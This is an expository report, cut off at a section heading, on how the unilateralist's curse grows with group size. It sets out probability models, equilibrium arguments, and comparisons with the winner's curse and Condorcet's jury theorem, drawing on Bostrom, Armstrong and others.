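# How the unilateralist's curse changes as the number of altruistic agents grows

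## The situation and the two probabilities that group size changes

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in decision theory and game theory. It arises when several people want the same good outcome, any one of them can take a risky step alone, and each relies on their own fallible judgment of whether the step is wise. As the number of people grows, so does the chance that at least one of them misjudges a harmful step and takes it.

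*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard illustration. Scientists developing an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the result could help people prepare defences, but it could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. None of the scientists is selfish, and the one who talks may be no worse a judge than the others. He happened to be the most optimistic about publishing, and his view decided the outcome for the whole group because any one of them could release the information.

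The agents must all share an aim, but *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper that preceded the article, leaves its content fairly open. The common good depends partly on people's wellbeing, but how that wellbeing is distributed may also matter, and some initiatives may be valuable in themselves. It is enough for the problem that the agents would agree about the step if they all knew its consequences.

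But they don't know its consequences. Each has private evidence and can misread the situation. The curse doesn't require them to be optimistic in general. Random errors are enough, even if their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. One agent must also be able to bring about the outcome alone. Once the paper is out, a second publication adds nothing, and it doesn't matter who published first.

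Finally, the agents have no agreement beforehand, and have not voted, pooled their evidence or put anyone in charge. People who hold the same dangerous result in different laboratories may not know that the others exist, and a scientist can hardly get an outsider's informed opinion on publishing the virus without disclosing it. The assumption may look artificial for colleagues in one laboratory, who could surely talk to each other.

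Real situations fit these conditions only roughly. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, lists much the same conditions and adds that a near fit is enough. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, give the example of the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. One team synthesised it and published the genome, which made the information public even if other researchers would have held back over biosecurity concerns.

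The problem also has a mirror case, in which any one agent can block an action that needs everyone's cooperation, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as formally equivalent, with the sign reversed. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, draws the same parallel with unanimity rules, under which the most pessimistic agent decides.

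### A model with two states

The simplest model of the group's mistakes comes from the theory of jury voting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to the HIV case. Each of n agents either acts (publishes) or stays silent, and publication happens if at least one of them acts. Publication would do net good in the good state of the world and net harm in the bad state. The two states are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. Each agent then receives a private signal, either "good" or "bad", which matches the true state with probability p, where p is greater than one half. Given the true state, the agents' signals are independent of one another.

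The group can make two errors: wrongful action, which is publishing in the bad state, and wrongful silence, which is failing to publish in the good state. One error may be more serious than the other, so the model assigns a loss of q to wrongful action and 1 − q to wrongful silence, where q lies between 0 and 1. If an agent believes with probability P that the state is good, publication has an expected loss of q(1 − P) and silence has an expected loss of (1 − q)P. Publication therefore has the lower expected loss exactly when P is greater than q.

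So q is also a threshold, and an agent wants the step to happen only if the probability of the good state is above q. When q is 0.5, the two errors are equally bad. When q is 0.9, wrongful publication is nine times as bad as wrongful silence, and an agent wants publication only when more than 90 percent sure that it would do good. For an airborne form of HIV, an agent might well set q above 0.9.

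An agent gets from a signal to a probability by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in odds. In the form given in *Bayes’ rule*, a text from the University of Dundee, it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal in the good state divided by its probability in the bad state. If signals are right 75 percent of the time, a "good" signal has probability 0.75 in the good state and 0.25 in the bad state, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1, which is a 0.75 probability that publication would do good. This is above a threshold of 0.5 but well below one of 0.9.

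The likelihood ratios of independent signals multiply. A "bad" signal of the same accuracy has a likelihood ratio of one third, so an agent who had one "good" signal and could also see two colleagues' "bad" ones would calculate odds of 3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 to 3, which is a 25 percent chance that the plan is good. She should then drop the plan, even though her own signal favoured it. In the model, agents can't see each other's signals, but they may still infer something about the others' evidence.

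What one agent should do depends on what the others do, so the theory uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* describes this informally as a situation in which each player's action is the best one given her beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct. For the scientists, this means that each follows a rule for turning signals into actions, and none could improve the expected result by changing only her own rule. The equilibrium is symmetric if they all follow the same rule, which is the natural case for agents who are alike and have had no chance to assign different roles.

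Armstrong proved that the best rule such agents could all share is an equilibrium. But an equilibrium need not be the best shared rule. If every member of a group of two or more publishes regardless of the evidence, nobody can change the outcome by holding back. This is therefore also an equilibrium, and it is disastrous whenever the state is bad.

### One agent's chance and the group's chance

A rule can involve chance. An agent might publish 30 percent of the time when her signal is "good" and never when it is "bad". The individual action probability, a, is the chance that a given agent acts in a given state. If signals are right 75 percent of the time, this agent's a is 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5 percent in the bad state and 0.75 × 0.3 = 22.5 percent in the good one.

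The group's chance of acting differs from a single agent's. Each agent refrains with probability 1 − a, so all n refrain with probability (1 − a)^n, and the group acts with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n. Bostrom and colleagues use this formula for agents who each follow their own estimate.

The essay on digital minds gives an example in which ten organisations share a goal, each judges correctly 90 percent of the time, and each acts on its own judgment. When the step would do harm, a is 0.1, and the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so at least one takes the step about 65 percent of the time. If they are equally reliable when the step would do good, the chance that all ten err and none of them takes it is one in ten billion.

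In that example, a stays at 10 percent however many organisations join, but agents who take the size of the group into account have reason to lower it. In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each agent sees a red or a green light, and a green light is right 75 percent of the time. When there are several agents, always acting on green is worse than acting on it only some of the time. How often each agent should act on green falls as the group grows, since with many agents somebody will probably still act if the step is a good one.

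In *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, each agent's probability of acting approaches zero as n rises, while the group's probability of publishing something harmful generally settles at a constant above zero. Both can happen because each added agent is another who might act, even though every agent becomes more reluctant. How the group's probability changes depends on which of these changes is faster.

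When a is small, the group's chance of acting depends almost entirely on na, the expected number of agents who act. This is because 1 − a is then very close to e^(−a), where e is the constant 2.718..., so (1 − a)^n is very close to e^(−na). The group's chance of acting is therefore about 1 − e^(−na).

If na grows without limit, the probability that somebody acts approaches one. If na approaches a positive number λ, that probability approaches 1 − e^(−λ). If na approaches zero, the probability does too. The table shows the group's chance of acting in one example of each case.

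| Individual action probability a | Expected number of actors | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | √n | 97.8% | 99.997% | above 99.999% |
| 1/n | 1 | 65.1% | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| 1/n² | 1/n | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

In every row, each agent becomes less likely to act as the group grows. In the middle row, each agent acts with probability 10 percent in a group of ten and 0.1 percent in a group of a thousand. Although each agent is a hundred times less likely to act in the larger group, the group's chance of acting is less than two percentage points lower. It can't fall much further, because it approaches a limit of 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. An observer who followed a single member of the large group would almost never see that member act, and could easily conclude that the group was safe.

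The middle row is an instance of the Poisson approximation, a standard result about rare events. When many independent agents each have a small chance of acting, the probability that exactly k of them act is close to e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, where λ is the sum of their chances and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). The chances can differ between agents as long as they are all small. When λ is 1, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody acts, a 37 percent chance that exactly one agent does, and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. So when the step does happen, a lone agent is responsible more than half the time.

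This applies separately to each state, with λG the expected number of actors in the good state and λB the expected number in the bad. λG is larger than λB if agents' signals carry any information and agents act more readily on encouraging ones. For a large group whose members each have a small chance of acting, the probability of wrongful action is about 1 − e^(−λB) and the probability of wrongful silence is about e^(−λG). To avoid both errors as it grows, a group would need λB to shrink to zero while λG rose without limit. If both numbers rise without limit, wrongful silence disappears and wrongful action becomes certain. If both settle at fixed positive values, the probabilities of both errors level off above zero, however many agents join and however rarely each one acts. The rest of this report examines which case holds for a given kind of agent, and why.

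## Agents who act on their own estimate: harmful action becomes nearly certain

Naive agents are the simplest to analyse. A naive agent acts exactly when her own estimate favours the step, without considering what the other agents may have concluded. Her chance of acting doesn't fall as the group grows, so na rises without limit, and in a large enough group somebody is nearly certain to take a harmful step. How large the group must be depends on the size of the harm and on how badly agents can misjudge it.

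Bostrom and colleagues model this with numerical estimates instead of "good" and "bad" signals. The step has a true value V, which is positive in the good state and negative in the bad one. No agent knows V, so each forms an estimate equal to V plus an error d, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution.

Suppose the step is harmful, so that V is negative. An agent acts only if V + d is above zero, which means that her error must be larger than −V, the size of the harm. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no larger than x. The agent then stays silent with probability F(−V), and her individual action probability is

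a = 1 − F(−V)

The formula for the group's chance of acting, 1 − (1 − a)^n, then gives a chance of wrongful action of

1 − F(−V)^n

For their figures, Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of errors lie between −1 and +1. V is in the same units, so an action with V = −1 does harm equal to one standard deviation of error. A lone agent takes such an action 15.9 percent of the time. The table shows how the chance of wrongful action rises with the number of agents at three levels of harm.

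| Number of agents | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 99.4% | 49.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 90.0% | 12.6% |
| 500 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 49.1% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability at V = −1 passes 50 percent with four agents. The exact figure for four agents is 49.9 percent, so the probability doesn't pass 50 percent until there are five.

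A mild harm is easier to mistake for a benefit than a serious one, but it does less damage. The expected loss is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that somebody acts. It is greatest for five agents when V is close to −1, at about 0.58, and for a hundred agents when V is close to −2, at about 1.8. So a larger group loses more, and its greatest expected loss comes from a more harmful action.

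### How many agents make a harmful step as likely as not

The group is as likely as not to take a harmful step when F(−V)^n equals one half. Solving for n gives

n = ln 2 / (−ln F(−V)) ≈ 0.69 / a

where ln is the natural logarithm and the approximation holds when a is small. If each agent has a one in a thousand chance of acting wrongly, about 690 agents are enough.

With normal errors, this number is about 4 at V = −1, 30 at V = −2, 513 at V = −3, 21,900 at V = −4 and 2.4 million at V = −5. The first extra unit of harm multiplies it by 7.5, and the next three by 17, 43 and 110. It grows this fast because large errors are very rare under a bell curve. For a large harm h, the chance of an error bigger than h is roughly e^(−h²/2)/(2.5h), so the number of agents needed grows roughly as 1.7h × e^(h²/2).

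Few dangerous steps are open to 20,000 people, but larger errors would lower the number of agents needed, because V is measured against the agents' typical error. If their errors were twice as large, a step at V = −4 would be as easy to misjudge as one at V = −2, and 30 agents would be enough instead of 21,900. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a reason to expect large errors where the stakes are highest. Extreme disasters are rare and leave little data, so people assess them with models and reach very different views.

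The bell curve is also an assumption. The Laplace distribution has the same general shape but makes large errors more common, so it gives quite different numbers for the same standard deviation. With it, about 96 agents are enough at V = −3, and about 1,600 at V = −5, compared with 2.4 million under the bell curve. Nobody can easily check which curve describes people's misjudgments of rare and dangerous steps, so the figures for severe harms are much less reliable than those for mild ones.

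In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongful action rises towards 1 as agents join, whatever the distribution of errors, with one exception. If errors have an upper limit and the harm is greater than that limit, no agent can mistake the step for a good one, and the chance stays at zero in a group of any size. Otherwise F(−V), the chance that a single agent refrains, is below 1, so the chance that all n agents refrain, F(−V)^n, approaches zero as n grows.

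### When more naive agents help

If the step is good, the group fails to take it only when every member underestimates its value enough to hold back. The probability of this is again F(−V)^n, now with a positive V. At V = +1, a lone agent wrongly holds back 15.9 percent of the time, which is also her chance of wrongly acting at V = −1. Five agents all hold back about once in 10,000 cases, and ten about once in a hundred million. The effect is strong even when the step has very little value. At V = +0.1, a lone agent holds back 46 percent of the time, but five agents all hold back only 2 percent of the time.

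A group usually meets both good and bad steps and can't tell beforehand which is which, so whether adding another naive agent helps depends on the mix. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied this problem for organisations in which any one of n units can approve a project, which they call polyarchies. Let aG be the chance that one agent takes a good step and aB the chance that she takes a bad one. Let β be the total harm at stake in the bad steps divided by the total benefit at stake in the good ones. If β is 1, taking every step would break even.

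Adding an agent to a group of n changes the outcome only if the n agents already there have all held back and the new one acts. This happens with probability aG(1 − aG)^n for a good step and aB(1 − aB)^n for a bad one. Leaving aside the cost of evaluating projects, which Sah and Stiglitz also include, the new agent therefore helps only if

aG(1 − aG)^n > β × aB(1 − aB)^n

As n grows, the left side shrinks faster than the right because aG is larger than aB. So for any β above zero, adding naive agents eventually does more harm than good. By then somebody will almost certainly take the good steps already, so another agent mostly adds bad ones. This happens at a larger n when the mix of good and bad steps is better, and Sah and Stiglitz prove that a better portfolio of projects calls for more units.

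With the error rates from the table, adding agents very soon does more harm than good. Suppose there are 200 possible steps, 100 with V = +1 and 100 with V = −1. One agent would on average take 84 of the good steps and 16 of the bad, for a net gain of 68. Two agents would take about 97 and 29, for the same net gain. Five would take almost all the good steps but also 58 of the bad, reducing the gain to 42. With twenty agents the gain is 3, hardly better than the zero gain from taking every step.

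The exact tie between one agent and two fits an earlier result. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compared two firms, either of which could accept a project, with two bureaus that both had to approve it. When good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the firms do better only if the probability of accepting a good project (aG) and the probability of accepting a bad one (aB) add up to less than 1. The same condition determines whether two naive agents do better than one. Here aG is 84.1 percent and aB is 15.9 percent, which sum to exactly 1.

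If agents judge this well, a better mix still doesn't justify adding many more of them. A third agent helps only if the benefits at stake outweigh the harms by more than 5.3 to 1. The required ratio rises to 28 to 1 for a fourth agent, 149 to 1 for a fifth, and about 625,000 to 1 for a tenth.

The decline is gentler when the steps vary more in value. Suppose V follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, as Bostrom and colleagues assume when they calculate how far cautious agents should raise their threshold for acting. The average gain per step is then 0.28 for one or two naive agents, 0.21 for five, 0.14 for ten and 0.09 for twenty. A group that always knew the true value would gain an average of 0.40 per step.

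Excessive caution changes the answer much more. If agents are so pessimistic that each takes only 20 percent of good steps and 2 percent of bad ones, a single agent has a net gain of 18 over the stream of 200 steps. The gain peaks at twelve agents, who take 93 good steps and about 22 bad ones, for a net gain of 72. Bostrom and colleagues allow for cases in which the curse offsets a bias towards inaction. They also use this point to answer the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. If scholars in the past were far too deferential to authority, a tendency to act unilaterally may have brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level.

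Armstrong goes further in defending many independent attempts. A market economy depends on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, and that usually are. His other example is a researcher who finds a promising molecule against malaria, with a warning of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even if many competitors are doing the same, because drug development has many later stages for finding dangers. In the model, β is small because a bad step does little harm if somebody will catch it later. This argument works for drug candidates but not for publishing the airborne virus, where there is no later stage. Armstrong says the curse matters most for extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies.

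### The highest estimate decides

A group of unbiased agents leans heavily towards action because one estimate above zero is enough for the step to happen. Only the highest estimate matters, however low or numerous the others are.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia, where many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. If other landowners had considered introducing rabbits and decided against it, their restraint did not prevent the damage.

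The highest of several unbiased estimates is biased upwards. In an example by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. The second column of the next table is calculated from the general formula in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*. The last two columns compare the highest estimate with the average of all the estimates for a harmful step at V = −1.

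| Number of agents | Mean excess of the highest estimate over V | Chance that the highest estimate is above zero | Chance that the average estimate is above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82.2% | 0.08% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 96.8% | 0.0004% |

The same twenty estimates can thus make the group almost certain to err or almost certain to be right, depending on whether it acts on the highest estimate or the average. Independent errors tend to cancel in the average, whose standard deviation shrinks to 1/√n, but not in the maximum, because each new agent either leaves the highest estimate unchanged or raises it.

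Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. They state the theorem in terms of the average estimate, though it is usually about majority votes. If each voter is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Naive unilateralists have the same evidence as such a jury, but each acts on their own estimate instead of combining it with the others'.

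A closer parallel comes from auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes oil companies bidding for drilling rights that would be worth the same to any of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but vary widely, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner has probably overestimated the oil. The petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell first described this effect in 1971. They remarked that a company might feel fine about winning against two or three rivals but should feel "ill" after beating fifty.

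Bazerman and Samuelson, in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, find that the winner's curse gets worse with more bidders and with more uncertainty about the value. The same two factors worsen the unilateralist's curse, since the mean excess in the table grows with n and doubles if the standard deviation of the errors doubles. If every error between −ε and +ε is equally likely, the highest of n estimates is too high by (n − 1)/(n + 1) × ε on average, according to Kagel and Levin's *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (2001). That is 60 percent of ε for four bidders and 75 percent for seven. The excess can never be more than ε in this case, but it has no limit when the errors are normal.

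The parallel with auctions is also limited. Bidders seek their own profit and the winner bears the loss, while an altruist's mistake affects everyone. An auction also normally has a winner, whose overestimate tends to raise the price, but an altruist's overestimate does damage only if it makes a harmful action seem beneficial.

Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than their own estimates suggest. Thaler explains that a rational bidder works out what the object is probably worth given that she has won, since winning implies that her rivals valued it less. A naive altruist makes no such correction. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore accepts the formal result of Bostrom and colleagues, but restricts it to agents who follow their own signal without considering what the others' inaction implies.

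## Why following one's own impression stops being rational as the group grows

Altruists can make the same correction as a rational bidder, and the two-signal model is the simplest way to show how. In this model, p is the accuracy of the signals and q is the threshold for wanting the step taken. An agent who follows her impression acts on a good signal and stays silent on a bad one. In all except very small groups, each agent could do better by departing from this rule, even though she can't see the others' signals.

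### The only case in which an agent's choice matters

Suppose a scientist in the HIV example has a good signal. If at least one of her colleagues publishes, the result will come out whatever she does. Her choice changes the outcome only if all the others stay silent, in which case she is decisive. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* builds its argument on this fact. The argument doesn't require her to believe that the others will stay silent, or to know what they have decided. Publishing and staying silent lead to the same result in every other case, so only the case in which she is decisive can give her a reason to choose one over the other.

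Let D stand for the event that she is decisive, and P(G | D, signal) for the probability of the good state given D and her own signal. If she acts instead of staying silent, her expected loss changes by

P(D | signal) × [q − P(G | D, signal)]

The first factor is positive whenever she could be decisive, so she should act exactly when P(G | D, signal) is above q. A lone agent follows the same rule, but she is always decisive, so she can rely on her own signal. An agent in a group must also consider what it would imply if none of the others acted.

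The answer depends on how the others behave. If they all follow their impressions, they all stay silent only when every one of them has a bad signal. A decisive agent with a good signal therefore faces n − 1 bad ones. One of these cancels her own signal, which leaves n − 2 bad signals, each with a likelihood ratio of (1 − p)/p. Since the prior odds are 1 to 1, the probability of the good state is

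P(G | D, good signal) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2))

The table gives the results for signals that are right 70 percent of the time.

| Number of agents | Chance that an agent with a good signal is decisive | Probability of the good state on her signal alone | Probability of the good state if she is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 21% | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 70% | 7.3% |
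| 10 | 1.2% | 70% | 0.1% |

With a threshold of 0.5, following one's own impression already stops being rational with three agents. Each agent with a good signal is 70 percent confident that publication would do good, but the probability is only 30 percent in the one case where her choice counts, so she should stay silent. Any of the three could improve the expected result by no longer following her impression, so it isn't an equilibrium for all of them to do so. The same holds at this threshold for any larger group and any accuracy between 0.5 and 1.

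The argument comes from voting theory. Proofs of Condorcet's jury theorem had usually assumed that people vote "sincerely", for whichever option their own information favours. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that this may not be rational for everyone, even if all the voters want the same thing. But under majority rule, a voter is decisive when the others are evenly split, and in the two-signal model this means that the others' signals cancel if they voted sincerely. The problem is much worse under unilateral action, because an agent is decisive only when her colleagues' evidence is as discouraging as it could be.

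One agent's restraint rarely changes the outcome in a large group whose other members follow their own impressions. In a group of ten, an agent who holds back despite a good signal changes the outcome only 1.2 percent of the time, because somebody else usually publishes anyway. When holding back does change the outcome, it is almost always for the better.

### The largest group that can follow its impressions

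An agent with a good signal is willing to act as long as the probability in the last column is at least q. Solving for n gives the largest group in which agents can follow their impressions:

n ≤ 2 + ln((1 − q)/q) / ln(p/(1 − p))

When q is 0.5, the second term is zero, so the limit is two agents, however accurate their signals are. Even with two agents, one with a good signal is indifferent, because her signal and her colleague's implied bad signal cancel out.

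With a lower threshold, following one's own impression can stay rational in a larger group. When q is 0.1, wrongful silence is nine times as bad as wrongful action, and the limit at 70 percent accuracy is four agents. But one or two agents with this threshold would act even on bad signals, because two bad signals still leave a 16 percent chance of the good state, which is above 10 percent. Following one's own impression is therefore an equilibrium only for groups of three or four.

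Raising the stakes further makes little difference, since even if wrongful silence is 999 times as bad as wrongful action, the limit is still only ten agents. With a high threshold, even two agents are too many. Suppose the scientists set q at 0.9 for the airborne virus. A lone scientist could publish on a good signal if her judgment were at least 90 percent accurate. But if a second scientist had the same result and followed her own impression, the first scientist's choice would be decisive only when the second had a bad signal, and the probability of the good state would then be 50 percent, which is below q.

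More accurate signals can also lower the limit. When q is 0.1, the limit is seven agents if signals are 60 percent accurate, four at 70 percent and three at 90 percent. Greater accuracy makes an agent's own signal more reliable, but it does the same for the bad signals of her silent colleagues, which outnumber hers.

### Why careful agents end up randomising

By the argument so far, a scientist with a good signal should stay silent. But if her colleagues reason the same way, they will all stay silent whatever their signals are, so their silence carries no information about the virus. She then has only her own signal, which gives a 70 percent chance that publication would do good. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so she should publish. But if her colleagues follow this reasoning too, they will publish when their signals are good. Their silence will again imply bad signals, and she should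 stay silent.

The regress ends if agents with good signals act only some of the time. A silent colleague may have had a bad signal, or a good one that she did not act on, so her silence is weaker evidence against acting. Suppose there are five agents whose signals are 70 percent accurate. If the others act on 30 percent of their good signals, a decisive agent with a good signal should put the probability of the good state at 57 percent and act. If they act on half of their good signals, the probability falls to 44 percent and she should hold back. If they act on about 42 percent, the probability is 50 percent. She is then indifferent between acting and staying silent, so she has no reason to choose a different rate herself.

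Randomising can help the five agents, even though it never helps a person deciding alone. Someone who bets on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time should choose heads every time. But if every agent with a good signal acts, the group takes too many harmful steps, and if nobody acts, it misses all the good ones. The group would do better if only some of those with good signals acted. Because the agents can't communicate, they can't agree on who should act, so they leave it to chance.

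There can also be equilibria in which agents ignore their signals. In one, everyone acts, but this depends on each agent being certain that somebody else will act. If each colleague might fail to publish for an unrelated reason, such as illness, an agent with a bad signal has some chance of being decisive. She would learn nothing about the state from her colleagues' silence, so she should trust her own signal and hold back if 1 − p is below q.

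Universal silence is an equilibrium only if the threshold q is at least p. When nobody else ever acts, each agent is always decisive and has only her own signal. A good signal puts the probability of the good state at p, so she will act on it if p is above q. She always will if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9 and signals are 70 percent accurate. In that case each agent is right to hold back given what she knows, even though the agents' combined signals may justify acting. In the good state, ten agents would on average have seven good signals and three bad ones. Anyone who saw all ten would put the probability of the good state at 97 percent, which is above the threshold.

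### The best shared rule is an equilibrium

To prove that the best shared rule is an equilibrium, Armstrong assumes that the agents value every outcome in the same way, are equally likely to make any given observation, and can't communicate. A strategy assigns a probability of acting to each possible observation. Because the agents are identical, they all arrive at the same strategy. Armstrong shows that if this shared strategy is a local maximum, meaning that the agents couldn't improve the result by all making the same small change, then no single agent could improve it by changing her own strategy, even by a large amount.

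The proof supposes that one agent could gain by switching to another strategy and derives a contradiction. The action is not taken only if every agent refrains, and the probability of this is the product of their individual chances of refraining. So if the others don't change, the expected result changes linearly with any one agent's probabilities. If switching fully would bring a gain, switching one hundredth of the way would bring one hundredth of that gain.

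The agents are identical, so the same small shift by any other agent would bring the same gain. If all n agents make the shift together, their gains add up, except in cases where the shift changes two or more agents' actions at once. These cases become negligible as the shift gets smaller. If each agent's chance of changing her action is one in a thousand, the chance that two particular agents both do so is one in a million. A small enough common shift would therefore improve the shared strategy, which contradicts the assumption that it was a local maximum.

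Economists already knew a more general version of this idea. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, used simple properties of common-interest games to repair the jury theorem after the discovery that sincere voting might not be rational. When a group has a single aim, its best strategy must be an equilibrium, because if any member could improve on it, it wouldn't be the best. So if sincere voting makes a large jury nearly infallible, some equilibrium must do at least as well. The argument guarantees much less for unilateral action, because it shows only that the best shared rule does at least as well as having everyone follow their impressions, which works very badly when there are many agents.

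Armstrong's theorem covers strategies that are only locally best, so a strategy can meet his condition and still be worse than a very different one. Some equilibria do not meet this condition. If all the agents in the universal-action equilibrium held back slightly more often on bad signals, the group would occasionally refrain, mostly when the state was bad, an improvement that no agent can produce alone.

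The reasoning about decisiveness also gives no guidance to an agent who is certain never to be decisive, as happens when everyone else always acts. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests in a footnote that the reasoning may need qualification where actions make a difference only jointly and one agent's choice is evidence of what the others choose. Armstrong avoids this problem by looking for the rule that would be best if everyone followed it, and by that standard universal action is clearly a bad choice.

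When the best shared rule involves chance, the equilibrium is weak, meaning that a single agent can change how often she acts on a good signal without changing the expected result. In the group of five, with a threshold of 0.5, the best shared rule leads to a mistake 33.3 percent of the time. If one agent starts to act on every good signal, the figure stays the same. If two do, it rises to 35.2 percent, and if all five do, it reaches 41.7 percent.

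Armstrong points out that the agents might also do better by taking different roles. If one of the five follows her impression and the other four always stay silent, the group errs only when her signal is wrong, which is 30 percent of the time. This beats the best rule that all five could share, but they would have to agree beforehand on who decides.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extended both the theorem and its caveats to all games in which the players share one payoff. In one of its examples, two identical taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. The team scores 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If both taxis must follow the same rule, the best rule is to toss a coin, which scores 1.5 on average. While one taxi tosses a coin, the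 other can't improve the average. But if the first favours one group even slightly, the second should always take the other group.

Emmons and colleagues prove that shared rules involving chance are generally unstable in this way, except in special cases where the randomising makes no difference. They also searched for the best shared rules in games with randomly drawn payoffs, and between 36 and 60 percent of the rules they found were unstable, depending on the size of the game. If two agents depart from such a rule together, they may do better, as the taxis can, or worse, as two careless scientists would.

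### Whether this refutes the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* offers its proof as a correction to the frequent description of the curse as a problem for any group of altruists who can act alone. According to the post, naive agents are irrational, and a group that reasons correctly doesn't necessarily become almost certain to take harmful steps as it grows.

Bostrom and colleagues had already made much of this argument, as the post acknowledges. In their conclusion they call the judgment that leads to the curse "naive". They also propose that each agent estimate the step's value on the assumption that her own estimate is the highest. This is one of three ways they suggest to follow their "principle of conformity", under which altruists should act alone less often, until the group has no excess of unilateral action. The essay on digital minds also lists the method among its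 remedies.

In the model with numerical estimates, agents can apply the remedy by raising their threshold for acting rather than by randomising. Bostrom and colleagues find that when V and the errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the best common threshold rises from 0 for a lone agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

The reasoning about decisiveness explains the first of these figures. V and the errors have the same variance, so on average half of any estimate is error, and an estimate of 0.54 implies an expected value of 0.27. If the other agent does not act, her estimate must be below 0.54, which lowers the expected value by 0.27, to zero. An agent exactly at the threshold is therefore indifferent about taking the step.

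Both sides therefore accept that naive agents are cursed and that rational agents would behave differently, but they disagree about how to describe the problem. If altruists could avoid the curse by reasoning well, it would be a mistake in their thinking, like the winner's curse, and they wouldn't need a special norm of deference. But good reasoning doesn't remove the whole problem, because the five agents using their best shared rule still make more mistakes than one of them deciding alone, even though they have five times as much evidence. That loss comes from their situation, in which any of them can act but they can't communicate.

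The post also suggests that Bostrom and colleagues were too generous in writing that the curse "is lifted" for rational agents. In their article, however, the phrase refers to Robert Aumann's theorem that agents can't disagree if they start from identical priors and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions. For agents who can't communicate, they say only that sufficiently rational ones can "manage" the curse.

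They write that even this approach "might typically be infeasible". People have a limited ability to calculate, and they can seldom put a number on the value of a real decision. An agent must also estimate how many others could take the step, and those others may have different priors or overlapping evidence. The post replies that its main conclusion doesn't require identical priors, and cites evidence that jurors and bidding firms often behave as the theory predicts. By contrast, Lewis and colleagues found in eight experiments that people often impose an event that looks only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more.

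An agent also has to know how the others are reasoning. In the same group of five with 70 percent accuracy, suppose an agent has a good signal and assumes that her four colleagues will stay silent. If they follow their impressions, the probability that publication would do good is 7 percent. If they use the best shared rule, it is 50 percent, and if they would never publish whatever their signals, it is 70 percent. Her signal and their silence are the same in all three cases, so she can't use them to tell which case she is in.

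## Agents who allow for others' silence: individual action vanishes, group error remains

An agent who allows for her colleagues' silence acts on only some of her good signals. The share she acts on falls as the group grows, and in a large group it falls almost exactly in proportion to 1/n. The expected number of actors and the chances of wrongful action and wrongful silence therefore each approach a fixed value in each state. The calculation comes from jury theory. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, asked how jurors would vote under a unanimity rule if each considered when her own vote would matter. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* applied their answer to scientists with a dangerous result.

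### The same game in a jury room

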